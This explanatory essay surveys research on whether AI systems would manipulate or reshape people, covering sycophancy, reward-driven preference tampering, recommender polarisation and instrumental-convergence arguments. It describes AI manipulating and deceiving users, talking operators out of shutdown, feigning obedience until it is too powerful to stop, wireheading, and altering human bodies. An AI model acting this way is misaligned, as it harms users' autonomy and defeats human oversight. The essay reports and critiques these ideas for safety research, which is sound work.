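# Would advanced AI reshape or manipulate humans to serve its goals, and how could we tell?

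## What does it mean to say that an AI reshapes people?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system reshapes people when its operation changes what they believe or want, what they can do, what their bodies are like, how many of them there are, or where they live. Almost any technology does some of this. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm, worry more narrowly that a system might achieve its goal more effectively by changing the people around it than by serving them as they are. This worry covers both chatbots that people already use and systems that nobody has built yet.

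*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how an AI could reshape someone with an invented user named Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing talk about her health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well, so training favours the soothing talk. The assistant ends up ignoring her original request and supporting her fast-food habit. Alice is sincerely content with this, though she might have found it horrifying at the start.

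Part of that story has since happened. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the behaviour to several changes that combined badly, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode is good evidence that training on users' approval can make a model more agreeable. OpenAI's account does not measure whether the update changed what users wanted, so the episode is not evidence that it did.

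### Goals, objectives and rewards

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which developers first train on a huge body of text and then refine. Much of the refining is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring process rates them, and an update makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The rating is called the reward. The objective is the quantity that the whole procedure pushes up, such as average user approval. A system's goal is the outcome that its behaviour steers towards across many situations, and having a goal in this sense doesn't require feelings or consciousness.

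These can differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines two such failures. In goal misspecification, the objective is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wanted, as satisfaction was for Alice's health. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but is wrong in new cases. For example, if users in training always complained about bad advice, an assistant might learn to prevent complaints, and the mistake would appear only with users who never complain.

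A misaligned AI is a system whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues point out that alignment can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These intentions can conflict. For example, a chatbot that keeps people talking for longer than they would like may still suit its developer.

Superintelligence means an AI system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. It is a stronger notion than artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all such tasks. An AI takeover is an outcome in which misaligned AI systems hold effectively all power over the future. Scenarios in which humans are confined or physically altered mostly assume both superintelligence and a takeover, but AI flattery could be a concern without either.

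An objective gives an AI system an incentive to influence people when changing them would raise its score. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), this incentive depends on the system's power as well as its objective. A system that can easily influence people often gains by changing them, because its reward usually depends in some way on what they do, but a system whose outputs barely affect anyone gains nothing by trying. An objective that is harmless in a weak system can therefore become harmful as the system gets more persuasive, even if no one changes the objective.

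### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Exploitation means taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances, and persuasion means influence that a person can at least in theory resist. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and treats deception as a type of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adopts these categories for Google DeepMind's experiments on human participants and also distinguishes nudging.

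A single case shows the differences. Suppose a hospital's chatbot is steering a patient towards an operation.

- Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which the person can inspect and reject. The chatbot shows her the trial results and explains them.
- Manipulation works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning. The chatbot plays on her fear of becoming a burden to her children.
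- Deception deliberately causes a false belief. The chatbot tells her that no other treatment exists, when one does.
- Coercion forcibly restricts her options. The chatbot threatens to end her care unless she signs.
- Nudging alters the way a choice presents itself and leaves every option open. The chatbot speaks of a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate.

For manipulation, El-Sayed and colleagues give a stricter test with three parts. The output must be likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It must do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. And it must be likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Akbulut and colleagues call the result a "faulty mental state", a phrase from the philosopher Robert Noggle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains,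 Noggle's idea includes not only false beliefs but also excessive guilt and attention fixed on something that hardly bears on the choice.

Real conversations mix these forms. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. They concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. The method of influence also doesn't determine whether the result is good. Good evidence might persuade someone to feed a child a nutritious meal that contains an allergen nobody knew about. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish process harm, the damage that manipulation always does to a person's ability to deliberate, from outcome harm, which follows only if the person changes and the change is bad for them.

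Nudges are the most disputed borderline case of manipulation. Their defenders argue that a surgeon has to mention either the chance of survival or the chance of death first, so some framing is unavoidable and choosing one deliberately isn't manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. This reply seems right, but it shows only that a deliberate framing can be manipulative even when some framing is unavoidable. It doesn't establish which framings are manipulative, and philosophers have reached no consensus on that.

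Definitions of manipulation also differ on secrecy and intent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. That fits a shopping assistant with a secret sponsor, but it fits poorly with nagging and guilt trips, which people call manipulative even though the target usually notices them. Intent is a harder problem. Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" circumventing someone's reasoning, but it is unclear what an algorithm does deliberately. A definition could require intent and so excuse the algorithm, drop the requirement, or treat manipulation as a lack of care about how the influence works. The three-part test above depends only on what an output is likely to do. This makes it more useful for AI systems, because an observer can apply it without first deciding whether a program can have intentions.

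### What can change

An AI that talks to people can most obviously change their beliefs and preferences. Preference shaping means changing what a person wants, whether or not anyone intends it, and people often approve of it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites public health work that treats changing people's wish to smoke as legitimate. It also argues that any design makes some actions easier than others and so affects what people come to want. A change in preferences therefore proves little by itself. Researchers have to compare it with a baseline, which is how the person's beliefs or preferences would have developed without the AI's influence.

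Capacities are what people can do, from weighing evidence to governing a country. People can lose a capacity without losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. By that standard, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS receiver has lost a skill but is not disempowered by it. Losing a skill disempowers people when they need it to see reality accurately, make their own value judgments or act on their values. People can also be disempowered without losing a skill. For example, a capable writer who is short of time may let an AI draft her public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment may misstate her position. For humanity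 as a whole, disempowerment means losing the ability to steer its own future.

An AI could also reshape people by acting on their bodies, without having to convince them of anything. Philosophers who write about free will have long imagined "global manipulation", in which someone reprograms most or all of a person's mental states at once, for instance by direct neurological engineering.

An AI could change a population without changing any individual in it. If it controlled who had children, or which regions had food, it would change humanity by changing who is born and who survives.

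### How the change can come about

An AI might plan it. Such a system works out that different people, or fewer people, would advance its goal, and acts accordingly. (Humans can also aim an AI at other humans, as a propagandist does, but then the plan is a human one.)

Training can lead an AI to reshape people without any plan to do so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot using simulated users' approval as the reward. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded it for doing so, even when they were only 2% of the total, and behaved properly with the rest. Neither the training method nor the starting model contained an instruction to manipulate.

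The change can also accumulate gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes firms, governments and individuals who each hand work to AI for sensible local reasons. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human participation. The paper argues that as they need people less, they respond to people less, even if no AI seeks power.

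Combining the targets with these routes gives the following cases.

| What changes | An AI plans it | Training rewards it unnoticed | Many small adaptations add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and preferences | A misaligned AI talks its overseers out of shutting it down | A chatbot encourages a user's drug habit because encouragement earns a thumbs-up | AI-made culture and companionship displace the human kind, and tastes follow |
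| Capacities | An AI keeps people dependent so that they cannot take back control | An assistant scripts a user's personal messages, wins high ratings, and the user never learns to write them | Workers and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over |
| Bodies | An AI with the goal of making people smile fixes their faces in a smile | | Over generations, people whose traits suit a machine-run world leave more descendants |
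| Populations | After a takeover, an AI keeps a small number of humans in a reserve | | AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and fewer people can survive |

Everything in the planning column or about bodies and populations is hypothetical. The remaining four cells concern systems and habits that already exist, though the evidence for them is uneven. Two cells are empty because today's training signals come largely from text and clicks, through which a system can do little to change anyone's body or the birth rate. The fixed smile is a standard example of perverse instantiation, which means meeting a goal as literally stated but in a way the people who set it would reject.

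### Why each route needs its own evidence

An observer who saw only the changed people could not tell which route had led there.

To show that an AI planned the change, researchers need evidence about the process behind its behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) cites a working definition on which a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. An incentive is much easier to establish. Analysts can draw a causal influence diagram, which shows which quantities in a system's situation affect which others, and use it to determine whether the objective would reward control over people before the system has done anything. But a system can have such an incentive and never act on it, or act on it without a plan. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a private scratchpad and found some reasoning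 consistent with strategic manipulation, but strained justification of whatever training had rewarded was far more prominent, so a search for plotting alone would have missed much of the problem.

The natural way to detect the effects of training is to compare a model with its earlier version on the same prompts. Williams and colleagues did this and found that their starting model behaved acceptably in nearly all cases, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no substantial difference. User satisfaction is an even worse check, because the training itself raises it. OpenAI reports that before the GPT-4o release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

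Neither method would detect slow change across a society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread over many agents, with no defining event, so every model involved could pass every test. The evidence has to come from long-run records of who earns money, who makes decisions and who can still do which tasks, ideally across places that adopt AI at different speeds. Such records are hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in user feedback on Anthropic's Claude between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not say why. The models could have got worse, different kinds of users could have begun leaving feedback, or people could have come to trust AI with more of their lives.

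## Why would an AI with its own goals want to change people?

Nobody has built an AI system that could plan to reshape humanity, so the case that one would try rests on reasoning about goals. The three main arguments are that an AI would change people because they are obstacles to its goal, because they are a means of reaching it, or because they are part of the goal itself. An objection that refutes one of these arguments may not refute the others.

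Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) laid most of the groundwork with two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. Changing people isn't on the list, so anyone who expects an AI to do it has to add premises about people.

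### People as obstacles

1. An AI has a final goal that it can advance by acting in the future.
2. It will advance that goal further if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and keeps its resources.
3. People can switch it off, retrain it or build a rival that competes for those resources.
4. People who don't want to do any of this are less of a threat.
5. So the AI has a reason to make people compliant.

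Suppose the operators of the pi-calculating AI plan to shut it down on Friday. If the AI talks them out of it, it will calculate more digits, so it has a reason to try even if it doesn't fear death or dislike its operators.

*Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's later book, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. But the obstacle argument doesn't require an AI to lust for power. Pinker also says that being smart is not the same as wanting something, which is close to the orthogonality thesis.

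The step from premise 4 to the conclusion is weak because making people compliant is only one way to reduce the threat they pose. They are also less of a threat if they are ignorant, powerless or dead. Bostrom writes that such an AI would often have reason to eliminate potential threats, and adds in a footnote that humans might be among them. He also warns that the thesis predicts which intermediate goals an AI would pursue, but not the specific actions it would take.

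### People as means

1. An AI's goal requires things that it cannot do or get by itself.
2. People control many of these things, including money, labour, votes and permissions.
3. What people do with them depends on what they believe and want.
4. Changing what people believe and want can cost less than paying them or forcing them.
5. So the AI has a reason to change what people believe and want.

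If the pi-calculating AI needs a second data centre, it needs investors, builders and a planning committee. Persuading a few committee members might be enough, and an honest case might persuade them. Premise 4 covers rational persuasion as well as manipulation, so the means argument doesn't show that the influence would be harmful.

An AI also has this reason to influence people only as long as it needs them. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence with mature technology that sends out self-replicating spacecraft to gather resources. Such a system would have little use for human labor or approval. He notes that human beings "certainly constitute physical resources", but that is a reason to use their atoms, not to change their opinions. The obstacle argument weakens similarly, since an AI that nobody could switch off or rival would gain little from anyone's compliance. Both arguments apply best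 to systems that are capable enough to influence people but still depend on them.

### People as part of the goal

1. An AI's final goal refers to something that people supply, such as approval, smiles or happiness.
2. Altering people directly is one way to produce more of it.
3. The AI searches widely for effective methods, and its goal rules out only what its developers thought to rule out.
4. For a capable enough AI, altering people would produce more of the thing than serving them would.
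5. So the AI has a reason to alter people.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) explains why it is hard for developers to avoid this by writing exactly the right goal in code. Programming languages have no basic term for happiness, so a programmer would eventually have to define it using arithmetic and the contents of memory. The programmer might be tempted to pick something simpler that usually goes with happiness.

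Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation show what might follow. In the version summarised by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. But the AI could get a more reliable result with less work by paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile. The programmers foresee this and forbid direct interference with facial muscles, so the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The programmers then change the goal to making people happy, and the AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains and leaves them switched on.

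Each repair blocks only the last method the AI found. The programmers have to foresee every unacceptable method, because the AI needs to find only one that they missed.

The smiling example comes from a real proposal. According to *Edge instantiation*, Bill Hibbard suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for many years, replied that such an AI would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. This is a stronger objection than the paralysed faces because the outcome involves no people. If a microscopic shape counts as a smile, making smiles with humans takes more resources than the AI needs to use.

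The same problem arises with happiness. A developer would have to decide whether a very simple program counts as happy when its "reward centre" stores a large number. If it does, the AI can mass-produce such programs and ignore people. Suppose the developer somehow gives the AI exactly the human concept of happiness. An AI that valued nothing else would still have reason to deceive. A mother whose son has died abroad might be happier if the AI went on writing his letters home. It would also have reason to rewire people who were prone to sadness, or to replace them with beings that are easier to please. (The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* includes human-like creatures engineered to approve of an AI's work.)

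Early tests could easily miss this. A weak system can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves as its developers hoped. The shortcuts become available once it can alter faces, brains or its own sensors. An AI whose goal is to maximise its own reward signal might take control of the signal directly, which researchers call wireheading. It would then not need to change anyone to earn rewards. But people could still unplug it, so the obstacle argument would apply again.

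### Wouldn't a clever system know what its developers meant?

Bostrom accepts that an AI clever enough to operate on human brains would surely understand that people who asked for smiles didn't want paralysis. But in a reply that IEET quotes, he says the AI's final goal is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers meant. It would care about their intentions only as useful information. For example, it could use them to work out how to look obedient until it was too powerful for anyone to stop.

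This is logically right, since a con man may understand his victim's wishes perfectly. But if an AI's good behaviour can always be a pretence, no amount of it is strong evidence of safety. IEET likewise warns in its summary that the assumptions behind such a sudden betrayal carry "significant epistemic costs".

Bostrom also assumes in his reply that the AI's goal is separate from its understanding of people, as it would be if a programmer had typed in the goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that this is true of language models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test drugs faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and then asked whether it would do the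 same. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, although the goal itself included no moral limits.

This is decent evidence that a modern AI needn't take instructions literally. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power, because Thorstad's question tested the model's answers, not its behavior. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval came to encourage harmful habits, though presumably it could still identify them as harmful. So language models, too, can recognize harm without being motivated to avoid it. Thorstad's point about scale is stronger. Some mismatch between what developers want and what they get is to be expected, but showing that it would be big enough for catastrophe takes a further argument.

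### Could an AI reason its way to ethics?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to close the gap between knowing and caring. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program in full. It leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that will never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. Nobody can settle every such question beforehand, so an AI with a complex goal has to learn what its goal is.

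To learn a final goal, an AI would need some standard for telling a better goal from a worse one, but meeting that standard would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard. The AI adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together, much as people do when they work out what they really want.

He then extends coherence from one agent to many. An AI that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp boundary between its future self and a descendant that continues its project. It likewise took over that project from its human designers, whose goals are bound up with other people's. Petersen argues that an AI that tries to make its own goals cohere with everyone's is doing something very close to ethical reasoning. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument doesn't cover an AI whose goal is simple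 enough to specify in advance, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact shape and alloy.

The weakest step in Petersen's argument is from inheriting a project to sharing its founders' purposes. A son can understand exactly why his father started the family firm and still sell it. Even if Petersen is right, his argument doesn't rule out reshaping people. People's goals conflict, and an AI that wanted them to cohere could either look for a fair compromise or alter people until their goals no longer clashed. It would have no reason to prefer the compromise unless it also gave priority to the goals people had before it intervened.

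### How much does instrumental convergence prove?

The obstacle argument relies on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which several philosophers think proves less than it seems to. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that the thesis conflates what is useful to have with what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Similarly, compliant humans might be useful to an AI that had no good reason to spend effort making them compliant.

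To see what rationality alone predicts, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are unknown. A number D(W) measures how well each possible outcome W would satisfy her. The value of an act A is then an average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

expected utility of A = sum over all outcomes W of D(W) × (probability of W if Sia does A)

Sia is a hypothetical AI that chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow draws Sia's desires at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and proves that for any two acts in a one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either one. So if she had to choose once between manipulating her operators and leaving them alone, she would be equally likely to do either.

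Some biases do appear when she has more options or makes several choices in a row:

- **She favours acts that leave less to chance.** If an act has one certain outcome, Sia may love it or loathe it. If it has many possible outcomes, her likes and dislikes partly cancel out. With four equally likely outcomes, and desires drawn from a normal distribution, its expected utility varies only half as widely as that of a certain outcome. Among three or more acts, the ones that vary more widely are more likely to come out on top (and also more likely to come last).
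- **She favours acts that leave her more choices later.** Suppose that she can take today's prize or wait for one of four others. If all five are equally likely to be her favourite, today's prize is the best only one time in five, so she will usually wait.
- **She often favours keeping her present desires.** If she keeps them, she can use them to choose between later options. If she changes them, her new desires may choose something that she now likes less.

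The bias toward keeping her desires bears most directly on people, because they might retrain her. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes even this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The other two biases could favor either changing people or leaving them alone. Docile people might be more predictable, but trying to make them docile could provoke a very unpredictable response. Gallow also stresses that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

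Thorstad makes a similar objection to a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They model an agent that moves between states of the world and collects rewards, and then consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so under most shuffles the agent gains more by staying on. Thorstad suggests replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it counts sheep. The theorem's logic then implies that most agents would go to Dreamland. Either Dreamland gives developers a simple safety measure, or counting states is a bad way to predict what an intelligent agent would do.

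He also questions whether shuffled values tell us much about real ones. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but a decent person's desire to help isn't a matter of luck. Upbringing made that value likely, and training might do the same for an AI. Gallow's even odds are limited reassurance for the same reason, since developers don't draw an AI's desires at random. Training on users' approval could make a desire to influence people much more likely than chance would.

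Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, but that the claim often fails to predict behaviour, because nobody can tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would be well placed whatever its goal. It is therefore most useful for the systems least like any that researchers can test.

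Even an AI that wants power may not want it enough to do something terrible. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such an AI to a state that seeks power but doesn't destroy every competitor, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the welfare of foreigners. The comparison is more reassuring about extinction than about influence, because states that would never exterminate their neighbours still aim propaganda at them.

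### Might an AI cooperate with people or ignore them?

A more hopeful argument draws on biology, where species with conflicting aims often find ways to coexist. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Swimmers and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, and people ignore plankton. On this view, a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them. Superior ability wouldn't make destruction more likely, because technology that makes it easier to destroy a rival also makes it easier to trade with the rival or stay away.

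The point about technology is a good one, because an AI that can talk to people can strike bargains that wolves and monkeys can't. But counting relationships between species doesn't give a probability for AI. The count leaves out species that a stronger one has wiped out, and indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest animals whose habitat people wanted for something else.

The argument is also mainly about whether humans would survive and avoid subjugation, and it is less reassuring about whether they would stay the same. Its cooperative outcomes include a kind of domestication, in which an AI looks after humans for the benefits they might provide. Domestication can change a species' body and temperament over generations, so an AI could reshape humans even while keeping them safe and well fed.

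### What are the alternatives to changing people?

An AI with a reason to change people usually has other ways to get what it is after.

| Option | If people are obstacles | If people are means | If people are part of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain with them | They agree to leave the AI running | They work for pay | They approve because the AI serves them well |
| Go round them | The AI moves to computers they don't control | Robots do the work | The AI takes over the signal that records approval |
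| Kill them | The threat ends | The AI loses their help | The supply ends, unless a substitute counts |
| Change them | They no longer want to interfere | They help willingly | Each person supplies more approval or happiness |

Suppose a town council plans to close the data centre where the pi-calculating AI runs. The AI could offer the town money, move its work elsewhere, or spend months convincing the councillors that they like having a data centre. It could also try to kill them, though that would probably provoke more opposition. The AI's goal alone doesn't determine which option is best. That also depends on how much money the AI has, whether it can find spare computers, and how likely the councillors are to notice its attempts to persuade them.

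An AI seems to have the most reason to change people when it needs them alive, can't offer them enough to win their cooperation, and can influence them with little effort. A chatbot that already talks to millions of people could try to persuade them with little extra effort, whereas operating on millions of brains would be a vast project. The obstacle and means arguments are therefore much stronger reasons to expect persuasion by AIs that still depend on humans than to expect AIs to remake human bodies after a takeover. Under the goal argument, however, even an all-powerful AI could have a lasting reason to alter people, but only if humans satisfy its goal better than any substitute that takes fewer resources.

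All three arguments show at most that an AI would have a motive to change people. To estimate how likely it is to do so, researchers would need to know which goals AI systems acquire and how much effort and risk each alternative would involve. For now, they can only guess at the effort and risk for a superintelligence, but they can already train models on different objectives and observe what the models learn to do to their users.

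## Can training teach an AI to change its users' preferences?

If people give higher scores after an AI has changed them, training can reward the AI for changing them, even if nobody wants this.

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in
- a set of actions that the AI can take
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action
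- a reward function, which gives a number for each step

The AI follows a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon.

This suits a game like chess, where the scoring never changes. But if the reward represents what a person wants, this means assuming that those wants never change. Carroll and colleagues, who came up with the example of Alice and her fast-food habit, drop that assumption in their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which includes the person's cognitive state as well as the state of the world. The cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change both the cognitive state and the world.

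Including the person's cognitive state in the state of the world would make the problem an ordinary Markov decision process. But someone would still have to decide whether the AI should satisfy the person's past, present or future preferences.

### A worked example

Suppose a music app has a listener who loves obscure jazz. Each session in which it finds her some earns 2 points. The app could instead spend one session, for 0 points, getting her hooked on chart pop. Pop is easier to supply, and once she likes it, each session earns 5. Over ten sessions the totals are:

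leave her taste alone: 10 × 2 = 20

change her taste first: 0 + 9 × 5 = 45

A system trained to maximise the total will learn to change her taste, provided it tries this often enough for the difference in score to affect training. It doesn't need a concept of taste. If it happens to push pop early in some training runs, and those runs score higher, training makes early pop more likely. But the second path is worth 0 by her original taste, because she never hears any jazz.

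The developer could subtract a penalty when the app changes her taste. The penalty would have to exceed 25, the difference between the two totals. Over H sessions the difference is

5(H − 1) − 2H = 3H − 5

so a penalty that just works for ten sessions is much too small for twenty, when the change gains 55 points. The developer would also have to detect the change and tell it apart from one that she would have gone through anyway. (An influence budget, which caps the total change, requires the same measurement.)

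Shortening the horizon so that the app considers only one session removes the incentive, because jazz earns 2 points and the switch earns 0. The incentive returns at two sessions, when changing her earns 5 and leaving her alone earns 4.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that is certain and irreversible. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, changing the person is the best policy over a long enough horizon. The proof assumes the AI maximises reward as the person feels it at each moment, which is only one of the objectives a developer might choose.

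### Which version of the person should the AI satisfy?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to the music app over ten sessions.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Does the app change her taste? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each session as she rates it at the time | Yes, 45 beats 20 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Every session as she rates it at the end | Yes, by at least as much | Ignores any objection she had before the change |
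| Initial reward | Every session by her original taste | No, 20 beats 0 | Holds her to old wishes |
| Natural-shift reward | Each session by the taste she would have had without the AI | No, if she would have gone on loving jazz | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave her taste on its natural course | No | Blocks welcome influence too |
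| Myopic reward | The present session only | No, 2 beats 0 | Ignores later costs, and quick influence can still pay |
| Privileged reward | Every session by one standard that the developer considers correct | Depends on the standard | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Only what every version of her rates at least as highly as having no AI | No, if she could have found the jazz herself | May permit nothing at all |

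Real-time reward appeals to anyone who thinks people should be happy at each moment. Carroll and colleagues illustrate its problem with an example in which a recommender can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The recommender loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy content, because he doesn't want it. After that, he rates the content at 100 points each time, so converting him raises the recommender's total reward if the interaction lasts at least three steps.

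Initial reward looks safer because the AI gets no credit for pleasing a person whose preferences have changed, but it can lead the AI to keep people from changing at all. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer recorded his preferences, the AI would keep supplying them, and if he lost interest, it would try to draw him back.

More surprisingly, an AI rewarded according to a user's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life if he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though by then he rates every step at −10.

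The cautious objectives avoid much of this by forbidding almost every action. Under constrained real-time reward, doing nothing is the only acceptable policy in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine. A tutor or therapy chatbot that did nothing would be pointless, since its job is to change people. Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence that every version of the person would welcome, but Bob's two versions disagree so completely that doing nothing is again the only acceptable policy.

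None of the eight objectives works in every example, and choosing between them depends partly on which preferences ought to count. The examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they can show that an objective might reward unwanted influence, but not how often it does. Some of the objectives resemble how real systems are trained. Training a recommender on clicks is close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have affected them.

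### Hiding the incentive

A short horizon prevents any influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out, and makes influence with delayed rewards less attractive. But it can also leave out the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a recommender trained to consider only the next click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may therefore give the recommender the same incentive as the music app.

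A developer who wants an AI with a short horizon may not get one, either. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied systems that can improve their scores by changing the people or data they will encounter later. The paper calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't. Running a second training process on top of the first can reveal the incentive, meaning that the learner starts to act on it.

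Krueger and colleagues showed this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now but gains one point at the next step. An agent trained only on its present reward should never cooperate, and under ordinary training agents almost never did. They then added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and copies of the best 20% periodically replace the worst 20%. With large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still learned only from its present reward.

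Cooperation is harmless in this game, but like the music app's trick, it gives up points now to create a situation that earns more later. An outer process can select for that trick even if no one changes the objective. The outer process wasn't always necessary, though. Without one, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

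Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, a remedy that moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A version of the music app that had just converted a listener would move on to another listener, and some other version would collect the 5-point sessions. In the simple tests, this cut the unwanted behaviour to roughly its ordinary level, except in some small populations. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further. Users in that simulation always become more interested in whatever topic they are shown, so some drift was certain, and the experiment tested only whether the training method made it worse.

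### Recommenders that polarise their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that plan ahead. Their causal diagram has a path from a recommendation, through the user's opinions, to later clicks. They call user tampering learnable if the recommender could raise its expected reward along that path. They say the recommender exploits user tampering if any of its recommendations differs from what it would have learned to recommend had its choices not affected preferences.

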